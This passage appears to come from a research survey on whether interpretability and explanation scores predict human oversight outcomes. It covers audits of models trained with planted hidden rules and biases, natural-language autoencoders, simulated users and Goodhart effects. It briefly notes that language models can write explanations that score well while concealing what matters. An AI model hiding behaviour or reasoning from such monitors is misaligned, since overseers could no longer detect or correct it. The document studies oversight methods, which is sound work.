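The studies with planted flaws share a weakness because the training that plants a flaw can damage the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the models from Pando and found that the quality of their general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. The models scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Much of the damage disappeared when Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same hidden rules with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

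After retraining, the logit lens improved most on the models whose quality had recovered most, and that recovery explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. In another set of 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may therefore be due to the test models.

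However, a tool can look worse on a better model. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical models with a bias about patients' sex, age or race, and had an AI agent audit them. A tool that reads activations as words revealed more about the racial bias in models with more medical knowledge, but less about the sex bias in models that conversed better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these links are correlations, which don't establish that damage to a model causes a tool to fail. All three interpretability tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

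AuditBench shows how much the choice of test model can change a ranking of tools. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about 2 points. A developer who tested tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that most of them worked. Similarly, a link between an interpretability score and audit success may hold on one type of model but not on another.

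### From audits to monitoring

Human auditors at Anthropic already use natural-language autoencoders on models that are about to be released. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's readings for one such conversation referred to Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The discovery was useful, but no second team worked without the tool, so nobody knows whether the researchers would have found the fault anyway. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript.

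Monitoring a model in use is more demanding than an audit because the tool has to process a huge number of conversations and false alarms accumulate. In May 2026, Anthropic said natural-language autoencoders required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. Using them on every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. Anthropic was working to reduce the computation required and make the tools more reliable, and its researchers still tried to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

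## Simulated users in place of human participants

An explanation score such as fuzzing or deletion rates the explanation by itself. Researchers can also give the explanation to a simulated user, a trained model or language model that takes a participant's place, and measure how well the simulated user does a task. The AI agents in the auditing games can serve as simulated users. A simulated user's success is only a surrogate for an oversight outcome, but it does depend on whether the explanation helps with the task.

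### Agents trained for a single task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, a method for choosing which explanations to test on people. Researchers write questions like those a participant would see, each with an input, an explanation and a known right answer. They train a small machine-learning model, the agent, on some of the questions, much as participants practise with feedback, and then test it on new ones. They train a separate agent for each explanation method and another without explanations, so any difference in accuracy reflects how much the explanations help an agent of that kind.

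Chen and colleagues tested an agent as a simulated user on three tasks. In forward simulation, the agent receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it also receives the output and predicts whether increasing one part of the input would increase that output. In debugging, the task closest to oversight, the agent receives up to 1,000 records with a model's outputs and explanations, and decides whether the model's training data contained an error. In the faulty data, the ages of 10% of high earners were replaced by the average, 38.

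The human results for forward simulation came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition. The explanations included two feature-attribution methods, LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). They also included Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the model's output, and a GAM, a simple model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

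| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Debugging | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
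| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between conditions were in the same direction for agents and people. LIME was by far the best explanation for counterfactual reasoning but of little use for debugging, where people who had it did no better than guessing. A single score for LIME that ignored the task could not have predicted both results. Small differences among agents did not hold for people. In counterfactual reasoning, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse, and Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore differences of that size.

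People were also much less accurate than the agents. Only some of the crowdworkers worked out how to use LIME's numbers in the counterfactual task, which asked whether a longer piece of furniture would cost more. In pilot studies, people had struggled when the furniture had three or more measurements, so the final version had two. A fuller definition of the importance scores had also misled several participants into thinking a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, so Chen and colleagues shortened it. An agent that receives only numbers would not have revealed this problem.

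An agent can also score low because of its own limitations. On the counterfactual task, the neural network that Chen and colleagues normally used was right 94.5% of the time after 16 practice examples with LIME. Another type of model was right 48% of the time after 16 examples but 99.6% after 64, so its low score did not mean that the information was missing.

### A null result with fraud analysts

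*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied SimEvals to an earlier experiment with professional fraud analysts. The analysts had reviewed online payments using a model's fraud score, either alone or with one of three kinds of feature attribution. None of the attributions had improved their decisions. Martin and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 payments and tested them on 500 others.

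The measure was regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. If perfect decisions would have earned $100,000 and the actual ones earned $91,000, the regret is 0.09.

| Shown with the payment | Agents' regret | Analysts' regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Score and LIME | 0.103 | 0.116 |

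For both agents and analysts, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the simulation reproduced the null result. This is weak support for the method, because a small, noisy simulation would usually find no difference even if one existed. The averages agree poorly. The agents did best with TreeInterpreter and the analysts with no explanation, and the rank correlation across the four rows is only 0.2. The agents also predicted analysts' decisions on individual payments no better than the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts draw on outside knowledge and lack the time to examine every detail as a model would.

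Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their agents were small models that had to learn each task from scratch. Researchers today can give a language model the instructions a participant would read.

### Language models as participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models that can process both text and images. They compared how people and models ranked the explanations, rather than the raw results. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means they were reversed.

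| Task | Human study | Average rank correlation | Models reliably above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rate interest in a film after one of six explanations | 0.76 | 13 of 14 |
| Teaching | Learn a rule from one of three kinds of explanation | 0.71 | 11 of 14 |
| Reliance | Judge a person's income, with or without an AI's advice | 0.67 | 8 of 14 |
| Model improvement | Edit a classifier's training data, using one of three dashboards | 0.57 | 5 of 14 |
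| Recourse | Rate willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

These figures are encouraging but overstate how well the method works. The comparisons for teaching, reliance and model improvement each covered only three conditions, and a random order of three has a rank correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. For reliance, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. The recourse figure measures whether models were less willing to follow more demanding plans, as people had been, and does not compare models with people directly.

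Reliance is the task most like a reviewer's, but its control group received no AI advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The ranking is also based on overall accuracy, which doesn't separate catches from false alarms.

Simulation failed most clearly on the model-improvement task. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes classifier and did best with a dashboard that combined information about the data and the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had matched the human ranking exactly in teaching and reliance, but here their rank correlation with it was −0.5. Some of this may be noise, because the test had only 116 patients, so each one changed accuracy by almost a percentage point. Of 420 sampled attempts, 21% contained a claim that contradicted the numbers supplied, but these errors did not clearly distinguish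 good attempts from bad ones.

A more worrying failure for oversight is that a simulated reviewer that already knows the right answer can't show whether an explanation would help a person who doesn't. The human reliance study had this problem in a version where people identified someone's profession from a short biography. The models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their performance, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results.

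### When a simulation preserves the ranking

Simulated users don't need to match people's accuracy to put explanations in the right order. Let μ_H(i) be people's average result with explanation i, and let ε(i) be the simulation error, the amount by which the simulated average exceeds it. Kenny and colleagues show that the simulation ranks explanations i and j correctly if

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)|.

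In the human teaching study, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the answer to change, and 61.4% with causal ones. The gap is 2.2 points. Suppose that simulated users score 20 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 21.5 points too high with causal ones. Their averages, 83.6% and 82.9%, are still in the right order because the errors differ by only 1.5 points, which is less than the gap. If the error for causal explanations were 23 points, the errors would differ by 3 points and causal explanations would wrongly come out ahead, at 84.4%.

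The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because unequal errors can also favour the better explanation. It implies that large differences in the human results should be easier to reproduce. Kenny and colleagues found some sign of this. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the size of the human difference had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that got the order right. Collecting more simulated answers makes the simulated averages more precise but does not remove the errors ε(i) and ε(j).

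Checking the condition requires the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace. The simulation's error is also likely to differ between tools when explanations affect how carefully people check. In the worked example of the surrogate paradox, reviewers caught 55% of errors with the old tool and 49% with the new one, because the new explanations made them less careful. A simulated reviewer whose care never changed would catch 55% with the old tool and 64% with the new one. The simulation is off by 0 points for the old tool and 15 for the new one, while the human results differ by only 6 points, and relying on the simulation would mean choosing the wrong tool.

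### Correcting simulated results with human data

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply the theory of surrogate endpoints to language models that stand in for participants. They don't require simulated and human results to match. Instead, researchers use a study with both to learn a calibration function, which converts a simulated result into the human result to expect. For example, people might catch 60% of the errors that simulated reviewers catch 90% of the time. Let W be the explanation method, X the known details of the case and the reviewer, Y* the simulated result and Y the human one. The calibration function is

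μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*],

and the estimated effect of a new method is the average of μ with that method minus the average with the old one.

Simulated users can stand in for human participants under two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is again Prentice's hardest criterion. It requires that, given X and the simulated result Y*, the method W makes no further difference to the human result Y. This fails if a method makes people careless without affecting the simulated users. The second, comparability, requires that simulated and human results are related in the same way in the calibration study and in cases with only simulated users. A calibration based on interpretability researchers might not hold for doctors.

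Persson and colleagues tested the approach on 417 real experiments with news headlines. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions, averaged over ten answers per headline, implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The best calibration raised this to 0.079 points, still only about two-thirds of the human effect, though the remaining gap could be due to chance.

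Researchers can test surrogacy on past treatments by checking whether the calibrated predictions match people's average results under each treatment. A mismatch refutes the assumption, but a match doesn't establish that it will hold for the next treatment. Persson and colleagues warn that nobody can validate simulated responses to a truly novel treatment without human outcomes. This is a serious limitation for explanation research because teams most want to evaluate the novel methods. Persson and colleagues recommend considering a human pilot, which is more valuable when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the treatment differs greatly from earlier ones.

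*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about behavioural research in general. It criticises the common practice of showing that a language model matches people in some experiments and then treating it as interchangeable with people in others. In the largest comparison it cites, covering 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. This kind of error is damaging in research on explanations, because human studies often find that explanations have no benefit and a simulated study could easily report one anyway.

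Even a small average error can mislead if it varies with the condition being studied. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. They prefer methods that use people's results to correct for such errors. One of these estimates an average as

human average − λ × (simulated average on the same cases − simulated average on other cases).

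Suppose people catch 55% of the errors in a small sample. Simulated users catch 70% of the same errors and 73% of those in a much larger sample, which suggests the small sample was slightly harder than usual. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 58%. Researchers choose a smaller λ when simulated users predict people poorly.

Simulated participants have so far only modestly reduced the number of human participants needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave about the same precision as 11,275 human decisions alone. Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulations to choose which designs to test on people. But a simulation that exaggerates small effects will also lead researchers to test designs that make little difference.

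### Available and used information

A simulated user can test whether an explanation contains information that helps with a task. Whether people would use that information is a separate matter. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the distinction precise by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. With information V, the ideal decision-maker's expected result is

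R(V) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V]],

where a is a decision, such as accepting or rejecting an answer, s is the truth about the answer, and u is the value of making that decision when s is true. The value of the available information is R(V) minus the best result possible without it.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right. A reviewer who accepts every answer without looking is then right 80% of the time. If an ideal decision-maker could reach 95% by studying the questions and answers, the available information is worth 15 percentage points. If real reviewers are right 84% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations raise their accuracy by only 2 points. Guo and colleagues call this effect the behavioural value, and measuring it requires an experiment with people. They also define the human-complementary value, which is how much of the attainable gain people's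 own decisions don't already capture.

They also prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the model's output cannot help an ideal decision-maker, who could already extract everything in it from those two. Such explanations help people only because people are not ideal decision-makers, so a simulated user can be too capable to show a benefit, as with the biographies. A simulated user can also exploit a pattern in an explanation that no person would notice. The agents may have done this with SHAP, when they found every corrupted dataset while people were right only 67% of the time.

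How people use information depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A simulated user that doesn't get tired, skim or come to favour a tool would miss these effects.

Current language models often imitate ordinary users poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people using AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike and too positive in their feedback, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) points out that simulated users also know too much and lack the variety of real populations. The errors can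 also vary with task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. That study simulated customers rather than reviewers, but errors that vary with difficulty could also distort a ranking of explanation methods if one method were mainly useful for hard cases.

### AI auditors as simulated users

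If a company plans to have AI agents do its audits, the agents' success in realistic tests is direct evidence of how well those audits will work. That success becomes surrogate evidence when someone uses it to choose tools for human auditors.

An agent's success with a tool shows that the tool's output contains usable information, but a person might not find it. A tool that helps an agent by giving it hundreds of feature descriptions might overwhelm a human auditor. An agent's failure is harder to interpret. In AuditBench, the agent often did not use a helpful tool that a trained researcher might have used. In CHIVE, activation-reading tools did not help agents that could read the whole transcript, but a person with only an afternoon to review a hundred transcripts might still benefit from a tool that pointed to the right passage.

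Agents may also trust tools too much, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests this with language models that look for security flaws in software and receive reports from an automated scanner. It also tries remedies developed for people, such as having the auditor commit to a judgement before seeing the tool's. If agents over-trusted each tool to the same degree as people, tests with agents could still rank the tools in the same order as tests with people. To check whether they do, researchers would have to give agents and people the same tools and the same models to audit, then compare which errors each group missed.

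## What happens when a score is used to select or optimise

Most studies linking explanation scores to people's results only observed the two together. But teams that rely on a score use it to pick the highest-scoring method or to train a tool to score higher. Both uses can weaken the link, and training can weaken it much more.

### Picking the highest scorer

Suppose a team has n explanation methods and keeps the one with the highest score. Let X be a method's score and Y its oversight outcome, each in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

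Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × ε,

where ε is everything that affects the outcome but not the score. Choosing by score leaves the average of ε at zero, so the expected gain in the outcome is

r × E[highest of n standard normal draws].

Among 100 methods with normally distributed scores, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between a heatmap's IoU and people's accuracy, although they compared photographs, not methods. If the correlation across methods were also 0.22, picking the highest scorer would improve the outcome by about 0.55 standard deviations over the average method, whereas measuring the outcome itself for all 100 methods and picking the best would improve it by 2.5. If the methods' catch rates average 55% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest scorer would catch about 57% of errors on average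 and the best method about 65%. The highest scorer would also have a 29% chance of being worse than the average method. Choosing from 1,000 methods would raise the gain only from 0.55 to 0.71 standard deviations.

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the mild form to drafting basketball players by height alone, when height is a useful but imperfect guide to ability.

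The correlation also shrinks among the methods that pass the selection. In the example it is 0.22 across all methods but only 0.09 among the top tenth by score, because the top methods have similar scores while their outcomes vary about as much as those of the full set. Someone who studied only the shortlisted methods could wrongly conclude that the score had been useless. The decline then slows, with a correlation of 0.07 in the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the gap between score and goal is normally distributed, the correlation among top scorers approaches zero extremely slowly.

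The same paper shows that the correlation can turn negative if extreme gaps are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one method in 100 exploits a flaw in the test, like the telltale marks that Chen found in fuzzing items, and gets a very high score although it is worse than average. A set of ten methods has about a 10% chance of including such a method, and a set of 500 has about a 99% chance. A team that picks the top scorer from 500 methods would therefore probably end up with a worse method than a team that picks from ten. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases where pushing a proxy higher stays useful, becomes useless or does harm, depending on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap.

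In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) could afford to test only five methods for describing neurons in image models in their human study, so they used a score to choose them. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contained the concept in each description. The score was the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. Crowdworkers then judged which images contained the described concepts for 100 neurons in each of two models.

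The five methods kept the same order on one model, ViT-B-16. On the other, ResNet-50, the best method stayed first but another rose from fourth to second. This is encouraging for selection, but most of the scores fell. The best method's score on ViT-B-16 dropped from 0.297 to 0.151, a loss of 49%, while the other four lost between 33% and 43%. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that noise in the crowdworkers' answers, about 13% of which were wrong, lowered the scores. Learning its descriptions from SigLIP's judgements may also have inflated the best method's original score, although that method did not lose the most on ResNet-50. The crowdworkers were checking whether descriptions fitted images, so the study can't show whether the chosen methods help people catch errors.

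### Interpretability and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares SAEs' explanation scores with their usefulness for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six degrees of sparsity, and scored the feature descriptions with SAEBench's version of detection. They then steered with 100 features from each SAE. A language model rated the outputs on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that fails completely on any of them gets zero.

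The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The selection formula uses an ordinary correlation, which for normal data would be about 0.45. The SAE with the best description score out of 100 would then steer about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, which is a worthwhile gain but less than half the gain from choosing on the steering score itself.

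The link also depended on sparsity. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 features active at a time, and −0.22 among those with about 520. Only the coefficient for the sparsest group was clearly distinguishable from chance. The average across the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that included zero, so part of the overall link may be due to sparsity affecting both scores.

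The researchers next kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This roughly doubled the average steering score, for example from 0.142 to 0.289 on the largest model. They report that the link with interpretability then disappeared, with a coefficient of −0.07 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07).

This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the −0.07 is for the percentage improvement in steering, not for how well the chosen features steered. If selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, both improve by 100%, so interpretability can't predict the improvement, but the first SAE still scores twice as high. The result does suggest that a high interpretability score doesn't predict how much an SAE will gain from choosing features by their effect on the output.

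In the study, better descriptions seem to go with more useful SAEs in general, but only modestly and not for every kind of SAE. The study tested steering, which is different from overseeing a model, and no people took part.

### Training a tool to score higher

Selection can only choose among existing explanations, whereas training produces new ones and can raise any part of the score, including parts unrelated to the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to raise a score that increases with length produces longer answers that are no better.

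Training on a proxy can also improve behaviour up to some threshold and then make it worse, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. The proxy can keep rising past that threshold, so a team that watches only the proxy won't know when to stop.

Natural-language autoencoders provide the most direct evidence about explanations, because they are trained to maximise a reconstruction score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained them on three open models and had a language model judge the explanations during training. To test whether the explanations were useful, the judge used only the explanation to answer questions about the original passage. Some questions depended on details, such as whether Alice had lent Bob a book or Bob had lent it to Alice. The explanations' advantage on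 these questions roughly doubled within the first few hundred training steps.

Unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. In the trained versions, 78% to 84% of claims contradicted the passage or had no support in it. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the corresponding text gave three incompatible names, all wrong. A reviewer would get more information from the later texts but would have to separate it from more invented claims.

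Any two things that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction causes more invented claims. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported if the passage didn't state or imply it, which could include correct readings of what a model was about to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on three Claude models, although the writing got worse there too.

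*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) showed more clearly that the reconstruction score doesn't always reflect whether a text is true. Before the main training, a natural-language autoencoder learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Zhang and Turner trained one version on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones. The two ended with almost the same score, accounting for 70% and 68% of the variation in activations. But 7.6% of the first version's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Even the first version's share had fallen from 21% during the main training.

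Training on the score did remove useless text. Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, and it disappeared after less than an eighth of the main training. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to rebuild the activation, but a false claim can help if it varies with the passage. Much of the score seems to come from the last paragraph of each text, which describes the final word of the passage. An autoencoder that learned only from such paragraphs accounted for 67% of the variation. The experiments used one small model, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite a lower reconstruction score.

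*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer could score well using a code that people can't interpret, as long as the scoring model understands it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing their texts, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the texts' ordinary meaning. But researchers have shown that language models can write explanations that score well while concealing what matters.

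### Moving to a new kind of tool

A score that works for one kind of tool may not work for the next, and medicine has the same problem with new classes of drugs. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) recounts that researchers first validated progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint in trials of chemotherapy. A later review had too few trials to tell whether it still worked for newer drugs that target particular growth signals. Poad and colleagues analysed 66 trials and found that it mostly did.

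Tumour shrinkage was a less dependable surrogate for progression-free survival. Once a treatment's effect on shrinkage was known, the remaining variance in its effect on progression-free survival was 0.03 for drugs that block one growth receptor, given with chemotherapy, and 0.19 across all treatments. Someone who had validated shrinkage only on that class of drugs would probably have trusted it too much for other treatments.

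A surrogate endpoint can become less certain when the disease changes, as well as when the drug does. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* describes two tuberculosis drugs that European regulators conditionally approved because bacteria disappeared from patients' sputum within two months. This surrogate correlates well with relapse in ordinary tuberculosis, but the drugs were for resistant tuberculosis, and there was no data on how reliable it was there. A score validated on a model's factual mistakes might be just as uncertain a guide to deliberate deception.

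Wrongly assuming that a better surrogate score means a better outcome can harm patients. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* recounts that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone was approved in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose. Later evidence, including a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years, showed that adding it to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk and increased hospital admissions for heart failure.

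Teams that move from SAE labels to free-text readings of activations are changing to a new class of tool. An SAE label describes a feature that recurs in many passages, so fuzzing and detection can test it on new ones. A free-text reading describes one activation at one point in one passage, so there are no other passages to test it on. Bad labels are often too broad or too narrow, but a bad reading may contain fluent, specific details that are invented, which fuzzing and detection were not designed to catch. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that such details may come partly from language patterns the describing model learned in training.

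Question-answering tests can miss the same errors, though they seem a natural replacement. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests in which a tool reads a model's activations and answers factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two tools was right 64% of the time, and so was the same language model when it saw only the original text. With Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% with the tool.

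A tool can therefore pass these tests without revealing anything about the model under review. Li and colleagues also found that when the describing model knew facts that the model under review didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. A reviewer could then read a confident account of the reviewed model's knowledge that actually reflects the describing model's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their tests too. They use the tests only to compare autoencoders, especially at different stages of training.

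### The case for optimising anyway

Optimising can still be worthwhile despite these failures, because a score can be improved. Lek and colleagues changed the one used to train natural-language autoencoders. The program that rebuilds the activation now also receives a noisy copy of it, and the score depends on how much the text helps remove the noise. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and held the share of unsupported claims near or below its starting level, though that share was still between 61% and 73%.

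Training on a score can also improve results that the score doesn't measure. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe SAE features. Another model wrote texts to fit each description, and the description's score was the highest activation that any of them produced. The trained model's descriptions beat those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in five of six settings on each of two measures not used in its training. In a test on one of the models, its descriptions of unrelated features also resembled each other less than Claude's did.

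This is a good result, though all these measures are automated and none tests whether people catch errors. Scoring only the highest activation may also favour descriptions that are too narrow. One description named a programming language and several of its components, and a text written to fit it activated the feature far more strongly than any recorded example. That description might mislead a reviewer who sees the feature activate more weakly in another kind of text.

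The best argument for using a score is that it can make human testing more productive. In the example with 100 methods, a team could choose ten by score and test them on reviewers. If the test measured the outcome perfectly, the best of the ten would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.55 for choosing by score alone and 1.5 for testing ten chosen at random. Most of the gain comes from the human test, but the score adds to it with almost no extra work. Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit from screening explanations with simulated users. People performed significantly better with the explanations that had done well in the simulations.

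A validated score could speed up training in the same way, if people regularly test the latest version and the team stops training when their results no longer improve. These tests are easy to drop once the score has a good reputation. The FDA introduced accelerated approval for urgent cases, but Weir and Taylor report that 73% of the drugs it approved in 2018 took some expedited route, many of them for conditions that already had treatments, such as gout and high blood pressure.

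## How to validate a score and decide with it

Before a team lets a score replace tests with reviewers, it needs experiments on many explanation methods that measured both the score and the oversight outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, takes the approach medical statisticians use to analyse such collections of experiments and adapts it to AI products. For example, a company might rewrite the instructions for its customer-support chatbot and have a language model grade the new version's answers. Schultzberg works out when the company can release such a change based on the grades, without first trying it on some of its users. With explanations, the change is a new explanation method, the grade is the explanation score, and the trial on users is a test with reviewers.

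### Why agreement with people isn't enough

A team with a new explanation method needs the trial-level association, which shows how reviewers' performance changed when the score rose in earlier trials. Developers usually validate a score by showing instead that it agrees with human ratings of individual outputs, or that it ranks whole systems as people do.

Results within a single experiment can't replace a comparison across experiments. Schultzberg constructs a case in which Prentice's hardest condition holds in every experiment, because the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but a higher surrogate value improves the outcome in half of the experiments and worsens it in the other half. Someone who knew only that a new treatment raised the surrogate could predict whether it improved the outcome no better than chance. Effects on the surrogate can also match effects on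 the outcome exactly across experiments even though Prentice's condition fails in all of them, so failing that condition doesn't rule a score out.

### Designing the study

Researchers first have to decide which explanation methods the result should cover. Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that past changes and the next one come from the same population, and mixing populations can produce an association that is absent within each one. If heatmaps generally scored low and helped reviewers little, while written explanations scored high and helped more, the pooled data would show a strong association even if the score predicted nothing within either class. In Schultzberg's numerical example, two classes that each have an R² of zero have a pooled R² of 0.81. Researchers should therefore define the classes before they look at the data.

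The reviewers should be people who do the job or have similar training. The test answers should include the kinds of error the team needs to catch, mixed with correct answers so that the team can count false alarms. The control group should see the same answers for the same length of time, with explanations from the current method or no explanation.

Each method then gets its own randomised comparison, which measures its effect on the score and on the catch rate. If reviewers catch about half of the errors, 200 judgements of wrong answers in each group give the estimated effect on the catch rate a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error is larger if a few reviewers make all the judgements, because one careless reviewer then affects many of them.

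Calculating the score on the same answers that the reviewers check can make the score and the catch rate seem more closely associated than they are. If those answers happen to suit the new method, both measurements will come out too high. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true R² of 0.6, the average estimate rose to 0.86 when the two measurement errors had a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.98 when it was 0.5. Using separate random samples of answers makes this problem much less likely.

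The study also needs methods with poor scores. Many teams will have tested only their best-scoring methods on people, and after the usual correction for noise, such a narrow range can make the score look stronger than it is. Schultzberg gives an example in which the true R² is 0.6, but the corrected estimate from changes with above-average scores is 1.

### Correcting for noise

Both effects are estimates from limited samples, and their noise hides part of the association. If R² is the true trial-level value, the value in the data will be close to

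observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × R²,

where κ_S is the share of the variance in measured score effects that comes from real differences between methods, and κ_Y is the same share for the catch rate.

Suppose that the true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 10 points across methods, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. For the catch rate, both figures are 5 points. Then κ_S is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92, and κ_Y is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.28. A researcher who didn't know about the noise would probably dismiss a fairly good score.

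The correction subtracts the noise from the variances. In the example, the measured catch-rate effects have a variance of 50, of which 25 is noise, leaving 25. The covariance between the two effects, about 38.7, needs no correction if the measurement errors are independent. The corrected calculation, 38.7²/(100 × 25), gives back 0.6.

The corrected estimate is unreliable when there are few methods. Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 interventions with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measures, and the corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17. With eight methods, as in the fraud study, it would be nearly useless.

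### Accept, reject or test

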